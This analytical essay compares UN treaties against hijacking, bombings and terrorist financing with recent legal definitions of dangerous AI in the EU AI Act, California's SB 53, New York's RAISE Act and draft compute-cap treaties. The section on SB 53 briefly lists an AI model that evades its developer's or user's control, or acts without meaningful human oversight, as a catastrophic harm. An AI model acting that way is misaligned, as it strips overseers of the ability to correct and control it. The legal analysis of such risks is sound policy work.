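Article 8 makes extradition easier without making it compulsory. It adds hijacking to the extraditable crimes in every existing extradition treaty between members, so they do not have to renegotiate each one. A state that extradites only under a treaty may use the convention itself as the treaty. For extradition, members also treat the hijacking as if it had taken place in each of the first three states listed above. This helps when a country's law allows extradition only to the state where the crime took place, which may be hard to identify for a plane in the air.

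### When the landing state refuses extradition

Suppose a Swedish airliner leaves Stockholm for Rome, and a Brazilian passenger holds a knife to a flight attendant until the pilot agrees to fly to Morocco. Police arrest him on landing, and Sweden asks for his extradition. Morocco refuses because, in this example, its law requires an extradition treaty and it has none with Sweden. Sweden, Brazil and Morocco all belong to the hijacking convention.

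Morocco may refuse to extradite the hijacker, since using the convention in place of an extradition treaty is optional. But it must then submit the case to its own prosecutors. Its courts have jurisdiction because the plane landed there with the hijacker on board, even though neither is Moroccan. Sweden must help with evidence under article 10, for instance by taking statements from the crew. Morocco must also return the plane and let the passengers continue their journey.

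The result would be the same if Morocco refused extradition because it considered the hijacking political. The convention leaves the political offence exception in place, so a state can still use it to block extradition, but it must still submit the case for prosecution. Governments probably found this compromise easier to accept than compulsory extradition, because they could protect a fugitive from an enemy's courts without letting him escape the law altogether.

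Morocco would have to submit the case to its prosecutors, but they could decline to bring charges if the evidence was too weak. A government that sympathized with the hijacker might encourage them to reach that conclusion, and article 7's only safeguard is that they must treat the case like any other serious crime. Sweden could challenge a sham decision, but it would have to show that the prosecutors had departed from their normal practice.

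If Morocco did nothing, Sweden could demand arbitration under article 12. If the two could not agree within six months on how to organize the arbitration, either could go to the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. Members can opt out of this procedure when they join. Ukraine used a similar clause in the financing convention to sue Russia.

The International Court of Justice examined the duty to prosecute in a case that Belgium brought against Senegal over Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad. The case arose under the 1984 convention against torture, which has a similar clause based on article 7. According to the court's *Summary of the Judgment of 20 July 2012* (2012), Habré had lived in Dakar since his overthrow in 1990. After a complaint against him in 2000, Senegalese courts found that they lacked jurisdiction because the country had not passed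 the necessary legislation. Belgium requested his extradition in 2005, but a court in Dakar held that he was immune as a former head of state. Senegal changed its law in 2007 and then argued that it could not afford the trial.

The court ruled against Senegal. It held that a state is obliged to prosecute a suspect, though it can be released from that obligation if it chooses to extradite. A state must investigate as soon as it has reason to suspect someone on its territory, even if no other country has asked for that person. Neither a lack of money nor Senegal's decision to refer the case to the African Union excused the delay. A month later, Senegal and the African Union agreed to create special chambers to try Habré, according to the International Law Commission (2014). By then twelve years had passed since the first complaint, and the ruling came only because another state was willing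 to sue.

Nollkaemper (2013), in *Wither Aut Dedere*, asks whether a state that is unwilling or unable to prosecute must extradite to one that is able and willing, a question he says the judgment did not fully address although the case raised it. In the hijacking example, it is therefore unclear whether Sweden could insist on receiving the suspect if Morocco failed to act. Sweden could more safely argue that Morocco had broken its duty to submit the case.

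### The bombings convention

The *1997 International Convention for the Suppression of Terrorist Bombings* (Centre for International Law, 1997) uses the same method but adds a specific intent. A person commits the offence by unlawfully and intentionally delivering, placing, discharging or detonating a lethal device in a public place, a government facility, a public transport system or infrastructure such as a power or water supply. "Lethal device" includes weapons that release toxic chemicals, biological agents or radiation. The person must also intend to cause death, serious injury, or extensive destruction that causes or is likely to cause major economic loss.

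Someone who sets off large fireworks in a crowded square without a licence may have unlawfully and intentionally discharged an explosive there, but has not committed the treaty offence unless they intended to hurt people or destroy the square. The hijacking convention has less need for this test of intent because there are few innocent reasons to take over a plane by force.

The bombings convention does not require a terrorist purpose. It covers a gangster who blows up a restaurant to kill a rival, if the case has a cross-border element. Article 5 mentions acts meant to provoke "a state of terror", which is close to the language of the failed 1937 treaty, but only in ruling out political, religious or similar justifications for such crimes. A prosecutor does not have to prove that the bomber wanted to frighten anyone, so the vagueness that critics found in the 1937 definition does little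 harm here.

The convention covers more participants than the hijacking treaty. It applies to people who organize or direct a bombing from elsewhere, and to anyone who intentionally contributes to a group's attack, either to further the group's criminal activity or knowing what the group intends. Someone who rents the flat where others build the bomb could therefore be liable.

Most of the convention does not apply to purely domestic bombings. Under article 3, these are cases in which the crime takes place in one state, the suspect and all the victims are citizens of that state, the suspect is found there, and no other state has one of the listed grounds for jurisdiction. If a man bombs a railway station in his own country, injures only fellow citizens and is arrested at home, his prosecution is a matter for national law. If he injures a foreign tourist or flees across the border, the full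 convention applies. The articles on legal assistance and prevention can still apply to domestic cases where appropriate.

Article 11 removes the political offence exception, which the hijacking convention had left in place, so a state may not refuse extradition or legal assistance solely because the bombing was political. Under Article 12, however, a state need not cooperate if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request is meant to prosecute or punish someone for their race, religion, nationality, ethnic origin or political opinion, or that cooperating would prejudice the person's position for any of these reasons.

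Articles 11 and 12 are compatible because article 11 concerns the political motives of the accused, while article 12 concerns those of the state seeking extradition. If a member of a banned opposition party bombs a ministry and flees abroad, article 11 prevents his lawyer from blocking extradition merely by arguing that he acted for a political cause. Under article 12, however, the lawyer can argue that the government is using the charge to persecute members of the party, or that he would not receive a fair trial because of his opinions. If the country holding him refuses extradition on either ground, it must still submit the case to its own prosecutors.

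The convention also contains the clause on armed forces that later divided negotiators of the comprehensive convention. When Pakistan joined, it declared that the treaty did not apply to struggles for self-determination against foreign occupation. Casey-Maslen reports that many states objected, including Finland, which considered the declaration contrary to the treaty's purpose. As with the 1973 convention, the dispute did not stop states from adopting the treaty, which entered into force in May 2001.

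### Why the financing convention needed a definition

Financing is harder to define as a crime than bombing or hijacking because a bank transfer looks the same whether it pays for a school or an attack. Drafters can make the transfer a crime only by referring to what the money is for, so in a treaty on financing terrorism they have to specify which uses count.

The United Nations' *International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism* (1999) does this in two parts. Article 2 covers anyone who unlawfully and wilfully provides or collects funds, intending or knowing that they will be used for either of the following:

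- **An offence in an annexed treaty:** any crime defined in one of nine earlier conventions and protocols listed at the end of the text, from the hijacking convention to the bombings convention.
- **Other violence:** any other act intended to kill or seriously injure a civilian, or anyone else not taking an active part in an armed conflict, when its purpose is to intimidate a population or to compel a government or international organization to do something or refrain from it.

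The annex lets the convention borrow definitions that states have already negotiated. Through these, the annex covers someone who buys a plane ticket and a gun for a hijacker. The sectoral treaties leave out small-arms attacks, so it is the general formula that covers someone who buys rifles for gunmen planning to shoot shoppers.

However, the formula is narrower than the definition in the draft comprehensive convention because it requires an intent to kill or seriously injure, so it does not cover attacks aimed only at property. If a donor pays saboteurs to blow up an unstaffed power station, the annexed bombings convention may apply. If the saboteurs plan to disable the station by cutting its cables, the donor probably falls outside both parts. The formula also does not make the violence itself a treaty crime. A person who pays for a shooting can be guilty under the financing convention,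 while the gunman is guilty of murder under national law but of no offence under the sectoral treaties.

The prosecution does not have to show that anyone used the money for an attack, so the central issue at trial is what the donor intended or knew. A person who gives to a charity without knowing that it buys weapons has not committed the offence.

States can extend the financing convention's annex without rewriting the convention. Article 23 allows any member to propose adding a treaty that is open to all states, is in force and has been joined by at least 22 members. Members adopt the proposal unless a third of them object within 180 days. The change takes effect after 22 members have ratified it, and applies only to those that ratify. This is still fairly slow, but it does not require a new conference or a new definition.

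Article 2 allows a state that has not joined one of the nine treaties in the annex to declare that, for its purposes, the treaty is not on the list. This prevents the annex from indirectly binding states to treaties they never accepted. The declaration lapses once the state joins that treaty. Because of these declarations, two members may have somewhat different offences under the convention, which weakens its effect on double criminality.

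Casey-Maslen reports that Yoram Dinstein, an authority on the law of war, called the general formula "certainly the clearest" definition, while another scholar, Di Filippo, saw it as the lowest common denominator. Egypt declared that it would not treat armed resistance to foreign occupation as terrorism under the convention, and Jordan, Namibia and Syria made similar declarations. Many governments objected. Pakistan had made the same kind of declaration about the bombings convention, which contains no general definition, so the formula alone does not explain the dispute.

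The financing convention shows that the act-by-act method can avoid defining terrorism when the prohibited act is harmful in itself, but not when the act is ordinary support and only its purpose makes it criminal. A treaty against supplying AI tools to criminals would have a similar difficulty, because giving someone access to a language model is as ordinary as transferring money. Its drafters could borrow the annex method and refer to existing crimes, and would need a general formula only for harms those crimes did not cover.

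### What the treaties share

The three conventions have many of the same parts, as their article numbers show:

| Provision | Hijacking, 1970 | Bombings, 1997 | Financing, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the offence | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Duty to punish it | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Jurisdiction | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Custody and enquiry | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Extradite or prosecute | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Basis for extradition | 8 | 9 | 11 |
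| Help with evidence | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| No political offence exception | None | 11 | 14 |
| Safeguard against discriminatory prosecution | None | 12 | 15 |
| Settlement of disputes | 12 | 20 | 24 |

Lawyers call the wording of article 7 in the hijacking convention the Hague formula. The International Law Commission found that, of the conventions drafted since 1970 that include a duty to extradite or prosecute, about three quarters follow this formula, including treaties on torture and corruption. The formula improved on the model used in a 1929 treaty against counterfeiting and again in the 1937 terrorism convention. The older model required a state to prosecute only after it had refused an extradition request, while the Hague formula requires it to act even if nobody asks for the suspect.

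Drafters can therefore write a new treaty by replacing the offence and keeping most of the rest. Nine months after the hijacking convention, states adopted the *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts against the Safety of Civil Aviation* (1971), which deals with sabotage and repeats the earlier treaty's extradite-or-prosecute clause. The 1988 protocol was simpler still, because it extended the sabotage convention to airports.

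New subjects sometimes need new kinds of provisions, though. The financing convention has several that would have been of little use against hijackers. It bars states from refusing legal assistance on the ground of bank secrecy, and requires them to make companies liable when their managers commit the offence. It also requires states to consider rules that would make banks check customers' identities and keep records for at least five years.

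A ready-made structure does not guarantee quick agreement. The 2005 convention on nuclear terrorism took seven years to negotiate, according to Casey-Maslen, even though drafters could copy much of the bombings convention. States must still decide in the offence article whom and what to punish, because the shared clauses do not settle this.

Drafters can also choose how specific to make the offence. When they prepared the 1973 convention on diplomats, they used the general term "violent attack" instead of listing individual crimes as the hijacking and sabotage treaties had done. AALCO explains that they wanted broad coverage and hoped to avoid arguments over a list. The final text names murder and kidnapping, then adds any "other attack" on the protected person. The phrase is fairly open but much less vague than "terrorism" because the treaty specifies whom the attack must target.

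### What states remain free to decide

The conventions rely on each state to make the offences crimes under its own law, and Senegal's experience shows what can happen when a state is slow to do so. According to UNODC, none of the treaties sets a specific sentence; they require only that penalties be severe or reflect the gravity of the crime. The same act may therefore bring twenty years in prison in one country and ten in another.

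States also keep some choice over jurisdiction, company liability and extradition. Under the bombings convention, they must be able to try crimes committed on their territory or by their citizens, but they can decide whether to cover attacks on their citizens abroad. They can make companies liable for terrorist financing through criminal, civil or administrative law. They may keep their usual conditions for extradition, except those the treaty removes. A country that does not extradite its own citizens can continue to refuse, as long as it submits their cases to its prosecutors.

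None of the three conventions creates a body to inspect whether members comply. Members have to report the outcome of cases to ICAO or the UN, but the treaties give nobody the power to reopen a weak investigation. Members can leave the hijacking convention on six months' notice and the other two on a year's notice.

Finally, states choose which treaties to join. Every UN member has signed or joined at least one, but in 2020 Cuba became only the fifth country to join all 19, according to UNODC's *Cuba becomes party to all 19 international legal instruments* (2021). If the hijacked airliner in the earlier example had landed in a country that had not joined the hijacking convention, that country would have had no duty under it to arrest the hijacker, extradite him or consider putting him on trial.

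## Did the conventions reduce the acts they named?

Hijackings fell steeply in the early 1970s, soon after states adopted the hijacking convention, but nobody has shown that the convention caused the fall. Researchers have studied airport security much more closely than the treaties, and those who tested UN measures directly found little or no effect.

### The fall in hijackings

Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, collected records of 1,101 attempted hijackings around the world between 1931 and 2003. Until the mid-1960s there were never more than ten a year. Attempts on flights from US airports peaked at 39 in 1969, and those on flights from other countries at 64 in 1970. US attempts fell to two in 1973. Attempts elsewhere fell more slowly, to a low of 14 in 1975.

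The convention was one of many changes in those years:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 1970 | Cuba, a favourite destination of hijackers, makes hijacking a crime |
| December 1970 | States adopt the hijacking convention |
| October 1971 | The convention takes effect |
| January 1972 | The United States orders tighter screening of passengers and baggage |
| August 1972 | US airlines must search passengers who fit a profile of hijackers |
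| January 1973 | US airports install metal detectors |
| February 1973 | The United States and Cuba agree to return hijackers or put them on trial |
| February 1973 | The United States requires police at passenger checkpoints |

Dugan and colleagues tested several of these changes, but not the convention. They applied a survival model, which estimates how soon one attempt follows another, to 826 attempts up to 1985. They controlled for the calendar year, the hijackers' motives and other features of each case. The three measures of early 1973 came within a month of one another, so the researchers had to treat them as a single package. For all hijackings, the package's coefficient was −0.949. Since e<sup>−0.949</sup> is about 0.39, the rate of new attempts was 61 percent lower once the package was in place.

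| Type of attempt | Change in rate after the 1973 package | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| All | 61% lower | Yes |
| Flights from US airports | 80% lower | Yes |
| Flights from elsewhere | 48% lower | Yes |
| Diverted to Cuba | 62% lower | Yes |
| Not terrorist | 63% lower | Yes |
| Terrorist | 47% lower | No |

The result for terrorists comes from only 123 cases, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 76 percent to a rise of about 17 percent. The measures may therefore have deterred terrorists nearly as well as other hijackers, or not at all.

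Landes (1978) also credited security and enforcement in an earlier study, *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking*, which used quarterly American data from 1961 to 1976. Dugan and colleagues report that he estimated there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings between 1973 and 1976 without mandatory screening and with the chance of arrest still at its 1972 level. Only 11 took place. The police caught every hijacker in those four years, and sentences handed down from 1972 to 1974 averaged almost 30 years. Because hijackers in 1973 faced screening, near-certain arrest and long prison terms all at once, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

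### Whether closing a sanctuary helped

Cuba offers the best evidence on whether denying hijackers a safe haven reduces hijacking. Using a statistical model, Dugan and colleagues estimated that the rate of attempts to divert planes there fell by about a third after Cuba's 1970 law against hijacking. The estimated probability that an attempt succeeded, meaning that the hijackers reached Cuba and escaped immediate arrest or death, fell from 86 to 50 percent.

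Researchers also found that several successful hijackings close together led to more attempts. An arrest on landing might therefore discourage imitators as well as stop one offender. The convention's duty to take suspects into custody could have reduced hijacking in this way. Cuba, however, used its own law and a bilateral deal to end sanctuary for hijackers, and joined the convention only decades later.

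Two of the study's results could reflect the convention, although the researchers did not interpret them that way. After October 1970, the odds of success fell by about three quarters for hijackings that began outside the United States. Most of those planes were not bound for Cuba, so a Cuban law cannot easily explain the drop, but the convention, which states adopted about six weeks later, might. The American screening order of January 1972 coincided with a 40 percent fall in the rate of attempts on flights from other countries, where it did not apply, and with no fall in the United States. The convention had taken effect three months earlier. But other governments were tightening security at the time, and the study has no data on their measures, so these patterns are only a reason to test the treaty's effect properly.

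### Direct tests of the UN measures

*UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* (Sandler, Enders and Cauley, 1990) tested international agreements using data from 1968 to 1988 and concluded that they had "no discernible impacts on terrorism". It used an interrupted time series, which models the usual pattern of attacks and then checks whether the level shifts after a given date.

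Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) describe the tests in more detail in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*. The tests covered the convention on attacks against diplomats, which took effect in 1977, and UN resolutions against hijacking in 1969 and 1970 and against hostage-taking in 1985. The researchers found a fall in hijackings after the hijacking resolutions only when they tested the resolutions together with the introduction of metal detectors.

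This is evidence against a large, immediate effect. It is weaker evidence against a gradual one, because a treaty works through national laws that states pass at different times, and a test built around one date can miss a slow change. The diplomats convention also took effect a year after the United States strengthened security at its embassies, so it would be hard to tell the effects of the two measures apart.

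Lum and colleagues searched more than 20,000 publications on terrorism and found only seven evaluations of counter-terrorism measures that met their standard of rigour. The evidence on punishment is also uncertain. In the model Lum and colleagues took from Landes, harsher sentences had no statistically discernible effect on hijacking, but Dugan and colleagues cite Landes as finding that longer sentences reduced it.

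### Whether attackers switched to other methods

A measure can reduce one kind of attack while total violence stays the same. Enders and Sandler (1993) looked for this in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, using quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. Their model, a vector autoregression, predicts each type of attack from past numbers of all types, so it can detect whether kidnappings tend to rise when hijackings fall. They found that metal detectors reduced hijackings, but that kidnappings and assassinations increased.

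Lum and colleagues pooled the results on airport security from several studies:

| Outcome | Average change per period | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hijackings | 6.3 fewer | 8.8 fewer to 3.1 fewer |
| Other attacks | 6.8 more | 3.7 more to 9.8 more |
| All results combined | 1.0 fewer | 2.9 fewer to 1.0 more |

A period was usually three months. The combined figure suggests that screening did not reduce the total number of attacks, but it counts a threat, a bombing and a hijacking with two hundred passengers equally. Lum and colleagues call the pooling illustrative because the results overlap and come from different periods. Much of the evidence also comes from the same few economists working with related databases. Other attacks might have increased even without screening. US State Department figures reproduced in Sandler's *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (2003)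 show 345 transnational attacks in 1973 and 530 in 1978, and many things besides airport security changed between those years.

Substitution also depends on what the attacker wants. A hijacker who wants to reach Havana has no reason to turn to assassination when the airport installs a metal detector, but a group seeking publicity or the release of prisoners can choose among several methods. Sandler told the US National Science Foundation (NSF) that fortifying American embassies reduced attacks on the buildings but led to more assassinations of officials and soldiers outside them.

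This evidence all concerns physical security, so it does not show that making hijacking a treaty crime pushed terrorists towards acts that no treaty covered. Such a shift seems less likely, because murder and kidnapping were already serious crimes everywhere and switching to them brought little legal advantage.

### A later test of the financing convention

The most favourable statistics concern the 1999 financing convention. *Measuring the Impact of Counter-Terrorism Financing Legislation on Terrorist Activity* (Davis, 2024) compared attacks before and after states signed the convention, using data on 190 countries from 1980 to 2018. Signing was associated with 14 percent fewer attacks and 25 percent fewer deaths in a database of domestic and international attacks, and with 64 percent fewer attacks and 49 percent fewer deaths in a database limited to transnational terrorism.

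Her models compare each country with itself over time and control for autocracy, the quality of regulation, money sent home by migrants and earlier attacks. But the published results list no controls for individual years. This is a serious weakness because many states signed the convention in the years around the attacks of 11 September 2001, when governments were also expanding intelligence work, border checks and military operations. A worldwide fall in transnational attacks after 2001, whatever its cause, would look like an effect of the convention.

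The two databases also give opposite results for well-regulated countries. Davis scores regulation from −2.5 to 2.5, and her headline figures are for a country scoring zero. For a country scoring 1, the first database implies about 6 percent more attacks after signing, and the second about 73 percent fewer. If the convention works by making banks and regulators more vigilant, it should work at least as well where regulation is good. Davis calls the results suggestive and does not claim that the convention caused the decline. She uses signing as a proxy for national law, assuming that states usually legislate within three months. That assumption is optimistic, given how long Senegal took to legislate under the torture convention.

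A University of Texas dissertation, *United Nations conventions for the supression of transnational terrorism*, suggests that the conventions may work indirectly. When a government joins, foreign aid donors may find it easier to monitor what it does about terrorism, which makes their threats to withdraw aid more credible. The dissertation finds that states received more aid after ratifying, and that aid was then more effective at reducing transnational attacks. If this is right, the treaties can reduce attacks even where they do not deter anyone directly, although mainly in countries that depend on aid.

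### Lockerbie

The conventions were also meant to settle what happens to a suspect, and court cases provide evidence of whether they did. A treaty could succeed at this without changing the number of attacks.

The bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killed 270 people in December 1988. Three years later, American and Scottish prosecutors charged two Libyans, and the American and British governments demanded that Libya hand them over. All three countries belonged to the 1971 Montreal sabotage convention, which lets a state prosecute a suspect at home instead of extraditing him. Libya, whose law barred the extradition of its citizens, replied that it had opened its own investigation and asked for the evidence. The Americans and British refused because they suspected the Libyan state of ordering the attack and did not trust it to try its own agents.

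In March 1992 Libya sued both countries at the International Court of Justice, arguing that they were trying to deprive it of its choice under the convention. Before the court had ruled on Libya's request for interim protection, the UN Security Council ordered Libya to comply and imposed sanctions. In April the court declined the request because UN members' duties under the Charter, including the duty to carry out Council decisions, take priority over their duties under other treaties.

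The stalemate lasted until 1998, when the United States and Britain offered a trial before Scottish judges in the Netherlands. Libya surrendered the two men in 1999, and in 2001 the judges convicted one, Abdelbaset al-Megrahi, and acquitted the other. The parties dropped the court cases in 2003, before any final ruling on whether Libya had met its obligations. The convention gave Libya a respectable legal argument for keeping the suspects, and bringing them to trial took sanctions and a compromise outside the treaty. The duty to extradite or prosecute works badly when the state holding the suspect may be behind the crime.

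### Ukraine's case against Russia

In 2017 Ukraine sued Russia at the International Court of Justice under the terrorism financing convention, over support for armed groups in eastern Ukraine. It pointed to money from private donors and to weapons, including the missile system that shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 in 2014, killing 298 people. The convention defines "funds" as "assets of every kind", and Ukraine argued that this included weapons.

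The court disagreed in its judgment of January 2024. It held that "funds" means resources that someone provides or collects for their financial value, so supplying a missile launcher or a training camp for use in attacks does not count as financing. This removed the weapons from the case. The court had decided in 2019 that the convention does not cover financing by a state, although a state must cooperate against financing by individuals, including its own officials.

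On the remaining claims under the convention, the court found that Russia had committed one breach by failing to investigate information from Ukraine about people suspected of sending money. The court rejected the claims that Russia should have frozen assets, prosecuted suspects or given more legal assistance, and it awarded no compensation. The convention's precise wording meant the judges did not have to decide who in the war was a terrorist, but it also excluded the most destructive support from the case.

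### What the list missed in Mumbai

In November 2008 ten gunmen from Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan, killed 166 people in Mumbai. The 1979 hostages convention covers their hostage-taking in hotels and a Jewish centre, and the bombings convention covers the bombs they planted. But many of the victims were shot with rifles, some of them at the main railway station, and the conventions do not cover small-arms attacks as such.

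Critics of the act-by-act method blame such gaps on a temporary solution that became permanent because each new treaty made a general definition seem less urgent. The IPU, a worldwide organization of national parliaments, argues that a universally accepted definition "would significantly advance global cooperation in countering terrorism." A general definition would have covered the shootings at the station. It could also have given other countries a duty to extradite or prosecute anyone who helped plan them.

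Murder was already a crime in both India and Pakistan, and the aftermath of the Mumbai attack mostly supports the argument that a general definition of terrorism would have added little. An Indian court convicted the only surviving gunman, Ajmal Kasab, of murder and waging war against India, and the authorities hanged him in 2012. Pakistan put seven suspected planners on trial in 2009, but the case stalled. Both countries belonged to the hostages and bombings conventions, which applied to much of the attack, so Pakistan already had a duty to extradite or prosecute. A general definition would have added another duty of the same kind, with no better means of enforcing it. The United States extradited another suspect, Tahawwur Rana, to India in 2025, but under the two countries' own extradition treaty.

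The gap could still matter in other cases, for example if a suspect fled to a country that has no extradition treaty with India and no power to try foreigners for murders committed abroad. But states also leave gaps by failing to carry out the treaties they already have, and new definitions would not close those gaps. Hewitt (2019) argues that incomplete implementation of the 12 conventions then in existence allowed perpetrators to evade prosecution.

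### Cooperation, deterrence and substitution

The record best supports the modest claim that the conventions help willing states cooperate. They give states a legal basis for arresting and trying people they might otherwise have to release, and a court can hold states to specific duties, as one did over Russia's failure to investigate. They do not make an unwilling government cooperate. Part of the reason, Sandler explains, is that every threatened country benefits when one of them acts against a terrorist group, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. Terrorists also look for the country with the weakest defences. A treaty with many members reduces the number of safe places, but one reluctant member can still provide a refuge.

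The case for deterrence is weaker. Cuba's experience suggests that fewer people hijack planes when they expect to be arrested on landing, and the hijacking convention was designed to create that expectation everywhere. To find out whether it did, researchers would need to compare what happened to hijackers in member and non-member states, and check whether hijackers changed their destinations. None of the studies above does this. Substitution is better documented, but only for physical barriers such as metal detectors, and the size of the effect is uncertain.

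## Can dangerous AI be defined in one formula?

Lawmakers have begun to write general definitions of dangerous AI, mostly to decide which companies must test their models and report the results. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains one. California's SB 53 of 2025 contains another, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same wording from 1 January 2027. Researchers have also drafted treaties that would ban AI above a certain level, but no state has adopted one. These texts measure danger by the computing power used to train a model, by the deaths and damage it could help cause, or by what it can do.

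### What each definition measures

Developers train a language model on a large body of text by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. They count the arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the total is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for every token, or fragment of a word, in the training text. Training a model with 3 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (3 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (6 × 10<sup>12</sup>), or about 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

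The AI Act already applies in part and takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The Act's general definition is of "systemic risk", which the official text in the European Commission's *Article 3* ties to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". Capabilities are high-impact if they "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Read literally, this means a model could stop qualifying when its rivals improve, even if it is no safer than before.

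A regulator would struggle to apply that wording alone, so the act adds a numerical threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its training took "greater than 10<sup>25</sup>" floating-point operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. An annex published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organization, lists the criteria the Commission must consider, such as the number of parameters and the size of the data set.

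California uses a higher number and adds a test of harm. In the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "frontier model" is a general-purpose model whose training took "greater than 10<sup>26</sup> integer or floating-point operations". A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring "more than 50 people", or to "more than one billion dollars" in property damage or loss. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

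- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

This general definition is therefore partly a list of acts, and it borrows existing crimes much as the terrorism financing convention does through its annex. Legislators could have chosen a different number of victims. An earlier version of the bill set it at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) uses the same wording as California's definition. It follows amendments to the original RAISE Act that the governor negotiated and signed in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier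 AI Models*.

The draft treaties start from capability. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, defines dangerous AI as systems with human-level or superhuman abilities, plus any others that pose "severe global or national security risks". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, aim to stop AI that is "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". Both drafts then use computing power as a stand-in for capability:

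| Text | Danger | Threshold in operations | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | 10<sup>25</sup> | Duties to evaluate the model and reduce its risks |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | 10<sup>26</sup> | Duties to publish safety plans and report incidents |
| Miotti | Human-level AI, superintelligence and other severe security risks | 10<sup>21</sup> | Regulation of developers and users |
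| | | 10<sup>24</sup> | Ban |
| Scher and colleagues | Superintelligence | 10<sup>22</sup> | Approval and monitoring of training |
| | | 10<sup>24</sup> | Ban on new training |

The highest threshold is 100,000 times the lowest. Part of the gap reflects what each threshold triggers. A ban needs more justification than a reporting duty, yet the bans start at lower levels. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training produces dangerous capabilities, which is why they set their limits low. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so a developer could not train either again under the agreement.

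### Duties and bans

SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. It does not make it a crime to create such a risk, or forbid a company to release a model that poses one. Smaller developers of frontier models have some of the same duties, including reporting critical safety incidents within 15 days, but only the large ones face penalties. The penalties are civil, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them.

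New York's version is stricter on both points. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million after a first violation. The EU also attaches duties to its general definition. When the AI Act bans something outright, it names the practice. For example, it bans systems that generate sexual images without consent, a prohibition lawmakers added through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

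The draft treaties come closer to criminal law. Miotti's would require states to prohibit developing, possessing or using AI above the higher threshold, but would let them set the penalties. Scher and colleagues would add legal prohibitions on research that advances towards superintelligence. They describe these prohibitions as narrowly targeted, but a computer scientist who published a cheaper way to train models might breach them. The breadth of the definition would therefore matter far more to her than it does to a company filing reports in California.

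### A small open model used for fraud

Suppose a gang downloads the 3-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation and runs it on a few chips. The gang uses it to write messages for thousands of romance scams and takes $60 million from 20,000 people.

Training the model took a hundredth of the computing power that triggers the EU's presumption. The Commission could still designate it, but only by finding its capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, which is implausible. The developer might still have some basic duties, though neither these nor a designation would affect the gang. If the developer made the small model by distillation (training it on a larger model's output), EU guidelines also count the larger model's computing power when deciding whether the small one is a general-purpose model, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge.

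The California and New York laws do not cover this case because the model is a thousand times below their threshold. They probably would not cover it even if the gang had used a frontier model and stolen $2 billion, because both laws count theft by a model only when no human meaningfully supervises it, and the gang is supervising this one. Thousands of separate scams also may not count as a single incident.

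Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement would require approval for a new training run of this size, but it would leave people free to use existing models. It would also ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a high-end AI chip, outside monitored facilities, but the gang could stay well below that limit.

Miotti's treaty is the only one of these texts that would apply to the gang, because it requires anyone "developing or using" a system above 10<sup>21</sup> operations to show that they follow proper safeguards. A bakery that used the same model to answer customers' emails would have the same obligation, whereas an ordinary law against fraud covers the gang but not the bakery.

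### A large model used only for research

Suppose a company with $10 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It keeps the model on its own servers and uses it only to search for new materials.

The AI Act probably does not apply. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes models that a developer builds and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", as well as research and testing before a model reaches the market or goes into service. The exclusion would not help a company that sold a general model to scientists, because a recital on the Future of Life Institute's site keeps other AI systems under the act even when people use them for research.

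SB 53 has no research exemption. The company would have to publish a safety plan that covers internal use. It would also have to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from that use, normally every three months. It would not have to publish a report on the model itself until it made the model available to others. New York would impose similar duties on the company but exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research. Both draft treaties would prohibit the training run, which is 200 times their limit.

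| Text | Small model used for fraud | Large model used for research |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | At most, basic duties for the developer | Probably outside |
| SB 53 | Outside | Safety plan and risk summaries |
| RAISE Act | Outside | Similar duties, but universities exempt |
| Miotti | Developer and gang must show safeguards | Banned |
| Scher and colleagues | New training needs approval, use allowed | New training banned |

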